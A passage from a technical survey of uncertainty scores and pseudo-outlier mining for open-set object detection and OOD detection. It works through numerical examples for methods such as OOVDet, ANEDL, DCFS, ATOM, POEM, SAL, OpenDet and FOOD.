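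The detector takes its gradients at an earlier layer, so they also depend on how strongly the layers in between respond to small changes. A gradient score could still plausibly pick out the zebra, because if the zebra's features point in the same direction as a horse's but are weaker, the class outputs will be identical and the gradients larger. However, a dim or blurred horse could produce larger gradients for the same reason, and it is an open question whether unknown objects produce weaker features in this detector.

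Gradient scores also take more computation than the scores in the last section, which need only the class outputs. The detector must run an extra backward pass, from the class scores to the chosen layer, before it can select anything. Chen and colleagues note that attribution gradients for many inputs can be computed in parallel.

### How Wu and colleagues chose high values

The formula doesn't determine whether unknown objects should score high or low. To find out, Wu and colleagues sampled proposals from 500 randomly chosen images and plotted the scores separately for known objects, background and unknown objects. The images came from the training and test sets of one benchmark and the test set of another. Known objects and background had much the same distribution, while unknown objects tended to score higher, so the researchers mine the proposals with the highest scores.

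This check used labels for the unknown classes. Wu and colleagues state that all labels were available, and they left out the second benchmark's training set because it has labels only for known classes. The detector never trains on the unknown-class labels, but they informed the design of the score, and the plots included test images from the benchmarks on which the researchers then evaluated the detector. The leak is small because the choice between high and low is a single decision. Still, good results on these benchmarks cannot confirm that high is also the right direction for other kinds of unknown objects, and a team with no labelled unknowns could not check the direction.

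Wu and colleagues also averaged the absolute gradient over channels at each position in the feature map. In a sample of 100 proposals per group, unknown objects had about twice as many values above 0.0002 as known objects or background did. They then used a larger sample, with 300 proposals per group from each of three dataset settings. As the threshold rose, values above it almost disappeared for known objects and background, but some remained for unknown objects. A few extreme positions could therefore account for much of the difference in the overall score.

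They compared the distribution of their gradient score with those of two other scores, including FOOD's energy score. Under the other two, background proposals formed a separate peak, which could interfere with mining. Under the gradient score, background and known objects overlap, so the high end of the ranking should contain fewer ordinary background proposals. These comparisons group all unknown objects together, so they don't show how the score treats the most important ones, those that the detector confidently assigns to a known class.

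### A Dirichlet distribution over channels

In *OOVDet* (January 2026), Su, Huang and Chen apply a Dirichlet distribution to the gradients themselves. They argue that scores based on logits may miss deeper uncertainty. Their detector receives a list of class names at test time, including some for classes without training images, and must reject objects that fit none of the names.

For each proposal, the method reduces every channel $c$ to two numbers. One is the channel's share of the total gradient magnitude, where $g_c$ is the gradient for the channel as a whole. The other is the number of positions in the channel with a positive gradient:

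$$x_c = \frac{|g_c|}{\sum_{c'} |g_{c'}|}, \qquad \alpha_c = \big|\{(i,j) : G_{ij}^c > 0\}\big|$$

The shares add up to one, so they form a point $x$ of the kind on which a Dirichlet distribution is defined, and the counts serve as its parameters. The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the density at that point:

$$U = \log B(\alpha) - \sum_c (\alpha_c - 1) \log x_c$$

$B(\alpha)$ is the same normalizing term as in the differential entropy formula. The detector mines the three foreground proposals with the lowest density and three from the background.

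Suppose there are three channels, with 5, 3 and 2 positive gradients. Then $B(\alpha)$ is $4!\,2!\,1!/9!$, or 1/7,560, and its logarithm is −8.93. If the magnitude shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the channel with the most positive gradients also has the largest share. The sum in the formula is 4 log 0.6 + 2 log 0.3 + log 0.1, or −6.75, so $U$ is −8.93 + 6.75, or about −2.2. If the shares are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) instead, that channel has the smallest share, the sum is −12.13 and $U$ is about 3.2. The method therefore mines the second proposal, where the counts and shares are mismatched, before the first.

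Rearranging the formula shows exactly what it measures. Let $n$ be the sum of $\alpha_c - 1$ over all channels and let $q_c = (\alpha_c - 1)/n$, so that $q$ gives each channel's share of the positive gradients after subtracting one from every count. As long as every channel has at least one positive gradient, and at least one has more,

$$U = U_{\min}(\alpha) + n\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, x)$$

where $U_{\min}$ is the lowest score possible with those counts, −2.24 in the example. The score measures disagreement between the channels where gradients are large and the channels where they are often positive. Su, Huang and Chen do not derive a reason why unknown objects should show more of this disagreement than known ones.

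*OOVDet* only slightly resembles evidential deep learning, although its abstract describes the gradients as "interpreted as Dirichlet evidence". Each Dirichlet parameter belongs to a feature channel rather than a class, and it comes from counting rather than training. Su, Huang and Chen use the counts because estimating the parameters properly would take a lot of computation.

The counts don't behave like evidence either, because higher counts can raise the uncertainty score. If the counts in the example rise from (5, 3, 2) to (9, 5, 3), which doubles every $\alpha_c - 1$, the matched proposal's score falls from −2.2 to −2.7, but the mismatched proposal's score rises from 3.2 to 8.1. Counts of (1, 1, 1) give the flat Dirichlet, which represents complete ignorance in an evidential classifier. Its score is −0.7 whatever the shares are, so complete ignorance gets a lower uncertainty score than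 the mismatched proposal.

"Low density" also has an unusual meaning in *OOVDet*'s mining score. Both $x$ and $\alpha$ come from the same proposal, so a low density means that the proposal's gradients are internally mismatched and involves no comparison with other objects. Normally, the density would be estimated from known objects, and a low value would mean that the proposal is unlike them.

The three gradient scores respond differently to the same changes:

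| Change to a proposal's gradients | GAIA-Z | Wu and colleagues | *OOVDet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gradient doubles | No change | Doubles | No change |
| Every gradient changes sign | No change | No change | Usually changes |
| Small positive values replace some zeros | Rises | Rises | May rise or fall |

*OOVDet* divides by the total magnitude, so it discards the overall size of the gradients, which is the main component of Wu and colleagues' score. The two detectors can also rank proposals in opposite orders. Suppose that all the non-zero gradients in the three-channel example are positive and that their total magnitude is 1. Wu and colleagues' score is then (5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1)/3, or 1.37, for the matched proposal and 0.87 for the mismatched one. Their score multiplies counts by magnitudes, so it is highest when counts and magnitudes agree, whereas in *OOVDet* agreement indicates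 certainty. On real proposals, differences in total magnitude might outweigh this effect. But although Binyi Su is an author of both papers, the two scores do not measure the same kind of uncertainty.

### Channels without a positive gradient

The Dirichlet density is defined only when every parameter is greater than zero, but a count of positive gradients can be zero. *OOVDet* gives no rule for this case. The README of the released code, *Zero-Shot Out-of-Vocabulary Object Detection* by the GitHub user binyisu, covers installation, datasets and running the detector, and gives no rule either.

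If the code applies the formula as written, a channel with only negative gradients contributes the logarithm of $\Gamma(0)$, which standard numerical libraries return as infinity. One such channel makes the whole proposal's uncertainty infinite. If all the gradients in a channel are zero, $x_c$ is also zero and the calculation subtracts infinity from infinity, so the result is not a number. Region features typically have hundreds of channels, so these cases could be common, and many proposals might tie for the highest uncertainty or have no valid score.

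Programmers often avoid such errors by replacing a zero with a tiny constant. Another possibility is to add one to every count, as evidential classifiers do with their evidence. The choice matters, as a third proposal with counts of (5, 3, 0) shows:

| Proposal | Counts | Magnitude shares | Score if 0.000001 replaces a zero | Score if every count rises by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | (5, 3, 2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −2.2 | −1.9 |
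| Mismatched | (5, 3, 2) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| No positive gradient in one channel | (5, 3, 0) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 11.3 | −2.4 |

The proposal with an empty channel is mined first with the tiny constant but last when 1 is added to every count. An even smaller constant would raise its score further, so a number that a programmer chose only to prevent an error could determine which proposals the detector trains on as unknown.

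GAIA's findings suggest that the tiny constant would be the worse choice. Chen and colleagues found more zero gradients on known images than on OOD ones. If the same holds for region proposals, channels without positive gradients may be more common on known objects, and the detector would tend to mine the objects it recognizes best. Anyone who reuses the score should first check this part of the code and count how many proposals it affects.

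## How are samples selected from unlabelled or auxiliary data?

A detector that mines its own region proposals has no way to determine whether a mini-batch contains any unknown objects. Other methods start from a pool of whole images, typically unlabelled photographs from the web, whose collectors know or can safely assume that some images belong to unknown classes. Selection then means separating those images from the rest. On a benchmark, researchers can also count the selection errors because they assembled the pool themselves.

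Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe such a pool as a mixture in which a share $\pi$ of the images are outliers and the rest come from the known classes. They define two error rates for any filter that flags outliers. $\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{in}}$ is the share of known images that the filter wrongly flags, and $\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}}$ is the share of outliers that it misses. The purity of the flagged set, meaning the share of it that really is unknown, follows from these:

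$$\text{purity} = \frac{\pi\,(1 - \mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}})}{\pi\,(1 - \mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}}) + (1 - \pi)\,\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{in}}}$$

A filter that looks accurate can produce a mostly mislabelled training set when outliers are rare. Suppose a filter flags 80% of outliers and 5% of known images. In a pool of 10,000 images that contains 1,000 outliers, it flags 800 outliers and 450 known images, so 36% of the flagged set is mislabelled. If the pool contained only 100 outliers, it would flag 80 outliers and 495 known images, and 86% of the flagged set would be mislabelled.

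### Selecting known images for self-training

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. A common method, FixMatch, uses the classifier's confident predictions on unlabelled images as training labels, called pseudo-labels. If the unlabelled images include zebras and the classifier has a class for horses but none for zebras, some of these pseudo-labels will be false. *ANEDL* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses an evidential network to keep such images out of this training.

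Yu and colleagues' network has one feature extractor and two output heads. A softmax head predicts the class, and an evidential head outputs evidence for each known class. They kept the softmax head because evidential training alone gave lower classification accuracy.

After ten epochs without pseudo-labels, ANEDL starts each epoch by scoring every unlabelled image by the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha_k$ of the class that the softmax head predicts. It then trains the softmax head on a fixed number of the highest-scoring images, using their predicted labels. This is the reverse of pseudo-OOD mining, since it selects the images with the most certain predictions and treats them as belonging to known classes.

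To detect outliers at test time, ANEDL instead uses the sum of the $M$ largest Dirichlet parameters. The invented inputs used earlier to compare uncertainty scores show why one score may not suit both selecting training samples and detecting outliers. The conflicting input, with evidence (10, 10, 10), has a total strength of 33, and the clear input, with evidence (20, 1, 0), has 24. Selecting by total strength would favour the conflicting input, although its pseudo-label would be a guess. ANEDL's training score ranks the clear input first because the parameter of its predicted class is 21, compared with 11 for the conflicting input.

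Yu and colleagues tested both scores on CIFAR-100, with 55 known classes and 50 labelled images for each. Selecting images for self-training by the predicted class's parameter gave a classification error of 26.7%, compared with 27.8% for the sum. They state the opposite in one sentence, but their results and their explanation both favour the predicted class's parameter. The sum was better for detecting outliers at test time, with an AUROC of 0.903 compared with 0.884. Adding the 25 largest parameters also worked better than adding all 55, because small amounts of evidence for many classes add up to a misleading total.

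ANEDL never draws up a list of outliers. It applies a loss that lowers evidence to every unlabelled image, known or not, and tries to spare the known ones through weights:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \frac{1}{K} - \hat p_k \right)^2 \psi_1(\alpha_k)$$

The bracketed term pulls the expected probabilities toward equality. The weight $\psi_1$ is the trigamma function, the derivative of the digamma function. It shrinks as evidence grows, from 1.64 for a class with no evidence to 0.095 with ten units and 0.01 with a hundred. For the clear input, the weights reduce the penalty from 0.44 to 0.19. For a weaker input with evidence (2, 0, 0), they reduce the penalty only from 0.107 to 0.087.

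However, the loss for unlabelled images also includes the divergence from the flat Dirichlet, which has no such weights. This divergence is 3.11 for the clear input and 0.63 for the weak one, and it enters the loss with the same multiplier. In this example, most of the penalty on a confidently recognized image comes from the term without these weights. The loss for labelled images has to counteract this, and it sets a target of 100 for the correct class's parameter.

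The weights still helped in practice. On the same CIFAR-100 task, AUROC was 0.884 with the standard evidential loss, 0.890 with the penalty on unlabelled images but no weights, and 0.903 with both. Classification error barely changed, at 27.0%, 26.9% and 26.7%.

The table compares ANEDL with OpenMatch, an earlier method that detects outliers with one binary classifier for each known class. The unlabelled pool and the test set both contain images from the unknown classes.

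| Dataset, known/unknown classes | Labels per known class | AUROC, OpenMatch | AUROC, ANEDL | Error, OpenMatch | Error, ANEDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6/4 | 50 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 6/4 | 400 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 55/45 | 50 | 0.870 | 0.903 | 27.7% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 55/45 | 100 | 0.865 | 0.911 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 80/20 | 100 | 0.868 | 0.911 | 29.5% | 28.5% |
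| ImageNet-30, 20/10 | 130 | 0.964 | 0.966 | 10.4% | 11.3% |

FixMatch without any outlier detector had an error of 43.2% in the first of these settings, so excluding outliers matters far more than the choice between these two detectors. ANEDL's advantage in AUROC is larger than the variation between runs on CIFAR-100, but small or negative on the easier datasets. Yu and colleagues took the table's OpenMatch results from the OpenMatch paper and tuned several of ANEDL's loss weights for each dataset. Unlike OpenMatch, ANEDL also corrects a bias in FixMatch's pseudo-labels, but Yu and colleagues found that this explains little of the difference. Without the correction, ANEDL still had an AUROC of 0.900 and an error of 27.0% in the third setting.

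### Spending a labelling budget on known classes

In active learning, a model chooses which unlabelled images human annotators should label next. It usually chooses the images it is most uncertain about, because their labels should improve it most. If the pool contains unknown classes, much of the labelling budget then goes to images that the classifier cannot use. *Dirichlet-Based Coarse-to-Fine Example Selection For Open-Set Annotation* (Wang, Zong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy called DCFS.

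They blame softmax for discarding the magnitude of the logits, as in the earlier horse and zebra example. DCFS uses the exponentials of the logits directly as Dirichlet parameters, without the usual "plus one", so adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every parameter by $e^c$. The expected probabilities remain exactly the softmax probabilities, but the strength $S$ changes. The paper illustrates this with a cat, which is a known class, and a lynx, which is not. The table gives its logits and the values that follow from its formulas:

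| Quantity | Cat | Lynx |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (1.3, 2.3, 1.3) | (0.7, 1.6, 0.53) |
| Softmax probability of "cat" | 0.576 | 0.572 |
| Dirichlet strength | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| Expected entropy | 0.920 | 0.874 |
| Mutual information | 0.055 | 0.104 |

The strength separates the two animals where softmax does not. Whether DCFS benefits depends on which scores it uses, and it selects images in two stages:

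1. **Coarse stage.** Add the expected entropy to a discrepancy score, fit a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the sums, and keep the images that probably belong to the group with low sums.
2. **Fine stage.** Among the images kept, send annotators those with the highest value of mutual information plus half the expected entropy.

Wang and colleagues compute the discrepancy score from two classifier heads on the same network. They train the heads on unlabelled images to agree where expected entropy is low and to disagree where mutual information is high. The score is the distance between the two heads' Dirichlet parameters, and a large distance suggests an unknown class.

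The coarse stage treats high expected entropy as a sign of an unknown class. But when two inputs have the same expected probabilities, the one with less evidence has lower expected entropy, so the lynx looks slightly more like a known class than the cat does. If both pass the coarse stage, the fine stage also scores the lynx higher, at 0.54 against 0.52. Mutual information would separate them correctly in the coarse stage, where the paper's introduction places it, but the selection formulas use it in the fine stage. In this example, only the discrepancy score could prevent the lynx from being selected for annotation.

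The training loss also weakens the argument against softmax. With these Dirichlet parameters, its main term is $\log S - \log \alpha_y$ for the correct class $y$, which is the softmax cross-entropy and doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit. Only the penalty on evidence for wrong classes fixes the scale of the outputs, and it applies only to labelled images.

DCFS nevertheless worked well. Wang and colleagues ran six rounds of labelling, with 1,500 images per round on the two CIFAR datasets, and then measured accuracy on the known classes. Results in the table are comparable only within a row. The table includes LfOSA, an earlier method that looks for images of known classes without accounting for how informative they are.

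| Dataset, share of unknown images | Random choice | Highest entropy | LfOSA | DCFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 80.5% | 81.8% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 74.1% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 85.2% | 86.1% | 82.8% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 52.7% | 50.9% | 48.2% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 53.9% | 50.4% | 52.1% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 55.1% | 50.1% | 57.3% | 60.4% |

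In the second row, LfOSA found more known images than any other method, but its accuracy was more than five points below that of random choice because the images it chose closely resembled those already labelled. Choosing by highest entropy also did worse than random choice. DCFS found the second most known images and had the best accuracy. On CIFAR-100, LfOSA did worse than random choice when 20% or 40% of the pool was unknown but better at 60%, which suggests that purity matters more when outliers are common.

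Removing the discrepancy score lowered the average over the three shares by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. Expected entropy must therefore work better on real images than on the cat and lynx, perhaps because unknown images often produce evidence for several classes. Replacing the evidential loss with plain cross-entropy lowered the average by 1.3 and 4.7 points. In Wang and colleagues' own results, this last version averages 54.6% on CIFAR-100, below three competitors, the best of which averages 56.3%. This contradicts their claim that it still beats all the other methods.

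### When the whole pool consists of outliers

An auxiliary dataset that shares no classes with the training data doesn't need to be sorted into known and unknown samples, but most of its images are too easy to reject. A traffic-sign classifier, for example, gains little from more forest photographs once it has learned to reject many of them. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore selects the outliers that the model scores as most similar to known data.

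ATOM's classifier has an extra output for outliers, and its softmax probability serves as the OOD score. In each epoch, ATOM draws 400,000 images at random from the auxiliary dataset and sorts them by OOD score, lowest first. It skips the first fraction $q$ of the list, takes the next 100,000 images and trains the extra output on them. With $q = 0$, it takes the hardest quarter, and with $q = 0.75$, the easiest. ATOM also makes tiny changes to some of the selected images to lower their OOD scores, so that the detector learns to resist deliberate attacks.

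This rule would select the zebra that every class-based score missed in the mining example. An image that the model confidently classifies as a horse has a very low OOD score, so ATOM puts it near the front of the list. This works because the image is already known to be an outlier, so the model's confident prediction must be wrong.

The main tests used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, as the auxiliary dataset. It contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images but does not overlap with SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The table shows the share of unaltered OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, averaged over six test datasets.

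| Known data | $q=0$ | $q=0.125$ | $q=0.25$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.07% | 1.30% | 1.36% | 2.11% | 2.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.24% | 1.69% | 2.34% | 4.03% | 5.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.38% | 26.91% | 32.43% | 32.30% | 38.56% |

The hardest outliers are clearly best for SVHN, but for the CIFAR datasets the detector improves when ATOM skips the hardest eighth of the list, which presumably contains most of the near-duplicates. When Chen and colleagues switched to ImageNet-RC, an auxiliary dataset with far fewer near-duplicates, skipping none ($q = 0$) was best for all three datasets. How hard the selected outliers should be therefore depends on how many near-duplicates the auxiliary data contains.

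With randomly chosen outliers and otherwise identical training, the detector accepted 2.65% of OOD images for CIFAR-10 and 51.50% for CIFAR-100. Even the easiest quarter of the list gave a lower rate on CIFAR-100, possibly because it excludes near-duplicates of known images, which a random draw includes.

Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, use a different measure of difficulty. Their model computes a logit $f(x)$ for "outlier", and the boundary score is

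$$G(x) = -|f(x)|$$

This score is highest when the outlier probability is near 0.5. For example, three auxiliary images with outlier logits of −6, 0.1 and 6 have outlier probabilities of about 0.002, 0.52 and 0.998. A rule that starts from the lowest OOD score, like ATOM's with $q = 0$, selects the first image. POEM selects the second and ranks the other two equally low. POEM would skip an image that the model confidently classifies as a horse, which excludes near-duplicates of real horses but also the zebra.

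The boundary score depends on the model's current estimate of the boundary, which may be wrong. POEM therefore keeps a probability distribution over the weights that turn an image's features into the outlier logit. In each epoch, it draws one set of weights from this distribution, selects the outliers with the highest boundary scores under those weights, trains the network on them and updates the distribution. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, occasionally selects images that would be passed over if only the single best estimate of the weights were used.

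Ming and colleagues report that POEM accepted a smaller share of OOD images than the greedy selection of Chen and colleagues, with relative reductions of 42.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.2% on CIFAR-100. Neither method uses a Dirichlet output.

### Purity and difficulty

ANEDL avoids uncertain images, while ATOM and POEM look for outliers that are hard to tell from known data. Both can be right, because the probability that a selected image is an outlier depends on the pool as well as the score. Let $f_{\text{out}}(s)$ and $f_{\text{in}}(s)$ be the densities of a score $s$ among outliers and known images. By Bayes' rule,

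$$P(\text{outlier} \mid s) = \frac{\pi f_{\text{out}}(s)}{\pi f_{\text{out}}(s) + (1-\pi) f_{\text{in}}(s)}$$

If the pool contains only outliers, $\pi$ and this probability are both 1 whatever the score, so a method can select images by difficulty alone. If 10% of the pool are outliers, an image with a score equally common in both groups has only a 10% chance of being an outlier. For that chance to reach 90%, the score must be 81 times as common among outliers as among known images. To select outliers reliably from a mixed pool, a method therefore has to choose easy cases, far from the boundary, where the two groups hardly overlap.

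ATOM's results on the CIFAR datasets fit the same formula. Suppose 2% of an auxiliary pool are near-duplicates of known images. At a score that is 50 times as common among known images as among outliers, about half of the pool's images with that score are near-duplicates. Near-duplicates can therefore make up a large share of the pool's hardest images even when they are rare overall, and skipping those images improves the training set.

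Chen and colleagues also studied this case mathematically, modelling the known data as a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions and the auxiliary pool as a mixture of many remote outliers, a few close ones and some known data. They proved that a detector can learn well from such a pool if it keeps only the samples whose distance from the centre of the known data lies in a suitable interval. The lower limit removes known data, and the upper limit removes outliers too remote to be useful. In one case, the number of labelled samples needed falls from $d^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, or from 1,000 to 100 for 10,000 dimensions. Real images are not Gaussian clouds, but the proof gives a reason why the best selection may lie between the easiest and the hardest samples.

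Background proposals are a mixed pool too, so a detector that mines the uncertain ones gives up some purity.

### How filtering errors limit the detector

Du and colleagues worked out how much damage such errors do to a detector that learns from a mixed pool. Their method, SAL, first trains a classifier on the labelled images. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for each image in the pool, using the classifier's own prediction as the label, and subtracts the average gradient over the labelled images. Next it finds the direction $v$ in which these differences are largest overall. The score of an image with difference $g_i$ is

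$$\tau_i = \langle g_i, v \rangle^2$$

Known images should have gradients close to the average and therefore low scores. SAL flags the unlabelled images that score above a threshold $T$, which is set so that about 95% of the labelled images score below it. It then trains a binary detector to separate the labelled images from the flagged ones.

The main theorem limits the detector's expected loss $R$. With a probability of at least 0.89, and under several assumptions about the data and the network,

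$$R \le R_{\text{best}} + \frac{3.5L}{1-\delta}\,\delta + \frac{9(1-\pi)L\beta_1}{\pi(1-\delta)T}\,R^*_{\text{in}} + \text{terms that shrink with more data}$$

Here $R_{\text{best}}$ is the loss of the best possible detector of the same kind, $L$ is the largest loss one sample can cause, and $\beta_1$ measures how quickly the classifier's gradients change. $R^*_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest loss a classifier can reach on the known classes.

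The second term covers outliers that the filter misses. With unlimited data, $\delta$ is the upper limit on $\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}}$, and $\delta$ is zero if the pool differs enough from the known data. A $\delta$ of 0.1 adds $0.39L$. The third term covers known images in the flagged set. It grows when the known classes are hard to tell apart and when outliers are rare. Its factor $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is 9 if outliers make up 10% of the pool and 99 if they make up 1%. Raising the threshold shrinks this term but also raises $\delta$, unless $\delta$ is zero.

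The theorem is more useful for showing these relationships than for calculating actual numbers. It requires the number of labelled images to grow in proportion to the number of weights, and modern networks usually have many more weights than the 25,000 labelled images in the experiments. It also applies only to SAL's gradient score, so a filter based on vacuity would need its own proof. Du (2025) presents the same analysis in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* and says formal research on how unlabelled data helps is lacking.

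The measured errors follow the predicted pattern. On CIFAR-10, SAL wrongly flagged 1.8% of known images and missed 17% of outliers when the outliers were photographs of textures. On CIFAR-100, which is harder to classify, it wrongly flagged 3.7% and missed 30%. If outliers made up 10% of the pool, the default in these experiments, about 84% of the images flagged on CIFAR-10 and 68% of those flagged on CIFAR-100 were outliers. Even so, the detector trained on the CIFAR-100 set accepted only 5.7% of texture images at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

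The choice of filter strongly affected results on CIFAR-100. Averaged over five outlier datasets, the detector accepted 1.9% of OOD images with SAL's score and 23.8% when Du and colleagues replaced it with GradNorm, another gradient score. Outlier Exposure, which treated the whole pool as outliers although 90% of it was known, accepted 18.9%. The methods also differ in their losses, but the result suggests that a poor filter can be worse than none. SAL's average comes from tests in which the pool and the test set contained outliers from the same dataset. A deployed system can approximate this overlap by learning from the images it receives, but a system that encounters new kinds of unknown objects after training cannot rely on it.

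## How are the selected samples used in training?

After a rule picks the pseudo-OOD samples, a loss changes how the network responds to them. Some losses remove evidence until the network has little support for any class, which raises vacuity. Others add an "unknown" output and raise its score, which lowers vacuity. This difference affects how the finished detector can reject an object and which samples the rule picks next during training.

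We can compare the losses on a hypothetical proposal whose Dirichlet parameters are 8 for its labelled class, 2 for another known class, 3 for unknown and 2 for background. These sum to a strength of 15, so with four outputs the vacuity is 4/15, or 0.27.

### Taking evidence away

The KL penalty in the 2018 evidential loss spares the correct class. If a sample should count as belonging to no class, the matching penalty covers every output:

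$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[D(p \mid \alpha)\,\|\,D(p \mid \langle 1,\dots,1\rangle)\big] = \log \frac{\Gamma(S)}{\Gamma(K)\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} + \sum_k (\alpha_k - 1)\big(\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(S)\big)$$

Here $K$ counts all the outputs, and the penalty is zero only when none of them has any evidence. The Prior Networks of Malinin and Gales also pull OOD samples towards the flat Dirichlet. Hu and colleagues, with their generated images, and Hu and Khan, with their text outliers, reward vacuity instead. In its simplest form, that loss is

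$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vac}} = -\frac{K}{S}$$

The KL penalty depends on the shape of the Dirichlet distribution as well as its strength. For the three-class inputs used earlier, the penalty is 3.11 for the clear input, with evidence (20, 1, 0), and 1.67 for the conflicting input, with evidence (10, 10, 10). The vacuity reward is slightly lower for the conflicting input because that input has more total evidence.

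$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vac}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}}$ have the same minimum, but their gradients differ more when evidence is very high. With exponential evidence, the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vac}}$ at logit $k$ is $K e_k / S^2$. The few-shot detector built on RegionCLIP can produce $7 \times 10^{10}$ units of evidence for one of its 17 outputs. The gradient at that output is then about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, so the vacuity reward has practically no effect on the proposals that most need correcting. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}}$ approaches $K-1$, or 16, so it continues to reduce the evidence. Swapping the two distributions inside the divergence keeps the same minimum but makes the gradient grow in proportion to the evidence. Here it would exceed $10^{11}$, which would make training unstable unless something limits it.

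### Adding an unknown output

Low evidence leads to a rejection only if someone sets a threshold on it. A separate output for unknown objects removes the need for a threshold. But a mined proposal labeled "unknown" also keeps its original label, either a known class or the background, in the ordinary classification loss, and the two labels can conflict.

Suppose a detector mines a labelled horse as an unknown sample and adds the loss $-\log p_{\text{unk}}$ to the usual $-\log p_{\text{horse}}$. With equal weights, the sum is lowest when both probabilities are 0.5, so training lowers the detector's confidence in a correct label to 0.5. Su and colleagues describe this as a conflict that makes it difficult for the unknown class to converge.

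Han and colleagues avoid the conflict in OpenDet by leaving the logit of the training label, $z_t$, out of the softmax:

$$p'_{\text{unk}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unk}}}}{\sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{UP}} = -\,p_t\,(1 - p_t)\,\log p'_{\text{unk}}$$

If the weight $p_t(1-p_t)$ is treated as a constant, the loss has no gradient with respect to the true class's logit $z_t$. It raises the unknown logit and lowers the remaining logits. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* describes this as making "unknown" the most probable class once the true class's logit is removed. For a mined horse, the target ranking is therefore "horse" first and "unknown" second. An unfamiliar object that only weakly resembles a horse should then have a lower "horse" logit, so "unknown" ranks first.

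The same target applies to the background. If OpenDet mines an unlabelled zebra, the two losses together train the detector to score "background" highest and "unknown" second. They never train it to score "unknown" highest on any sample, so whether it reports a zebra as unknown at test time depends on how this second-highest score generalises.

The weight $p_t(1-p_t)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the network gives the training label a probability of 0.5. Han and colleagues modelled it on entropy and found it easier to optimise. Of the five background proposals in the earlier mining example, the traffic cone, the tractor and the part of a horse each get a weight of about 0.25, and the patch of grass gets only 0.02, which is desirable. But the zebra gets only 0.007, because the network classifies it as a horse with high confidence and assigns background a tiny probability. OpenDet's selection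 rule would probably miss this zebra, and even if selected, it would contribute little to the loss.

*Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* argues that a single unknown class is inaccurate because unknown objects may belong to several categories. Its detector instead treats everything outside the regions of the known classes as unknown. The design of OpenDet's classifier partly supports this objection. Each logit is 20 times the cosine similarity between the proposal's features and one weight vector per class, so a perfect match scores 20. If 20 kinds of unknown object had features at right angles to one another, a single vector equally close to all of them would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{20}$ to each, and every logit would be only about 4.5. That may be enough for the unknown class to rank second, but its logit has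 less room to rise than a known class's logit.

#### FOOD's separate sigmoid

FOOD uses a sigmoid, which depends on the unknown logit alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{u} = \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{i \in F'} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\delta_1 z_{\text{unk},i}}\big) + \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{i \in B'} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\delta_2 z_{\text{unk},i}}\big)$$

$F'$ and $B'$ are the mined foreground and background proposals, $N_F$ and $N_B$ are their numbers, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the steepness of the sigmoid. The loss raises the unknown logit without changing the others, whereas OpenDet's loss also lowers the logits of the competing classes. The loss averages over each group separately, and FOOD mines three foreground proposals for every twelve background ones, so each foreground proposal has four times the weight of a background one when $\delta_1 = \delta_2$.

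Every sample in this loss is a positive example of "unknown". If this were the only loss, the network could therefore minimize it by giving everything a high unknown logit. The ordinary cross-entropy loss prevents this because it counts the unknown output as a wrong answer for each labelled proposal.

At test time, FOOD replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over all classes because Su and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a threshold for the sigmoid. The softmax also depends on the other classes' logits, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee rejection. With a slope of 1, an unknown logit of 3 gives a sigmoid probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. But if the logit for "horse" is 6, the softmax gives "unknown" a probability of less than 0.05.

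The survey *Beyond Few-shot Object Detection* (2024) says that FOOD's learner for the unknown class does not rely on pseudo-unknown samples. This is true only of generated samples, because both sums in the formula run over mined ones.

#### Taking overlap into account

FOODv2 adds the quality of the box to its unknown objective to improve the boundary between known objects and pseudo-unknown ones, according to *Beyond Few-shot Object Detection*. For example, two boxes might be mined from the same labelled horse, one with an IoU of 0.95 that shows little besides the horse, and one with an IoU of 0.55 that also includes much of what is next to it. An "unknown" label is much less plausible for the first box.

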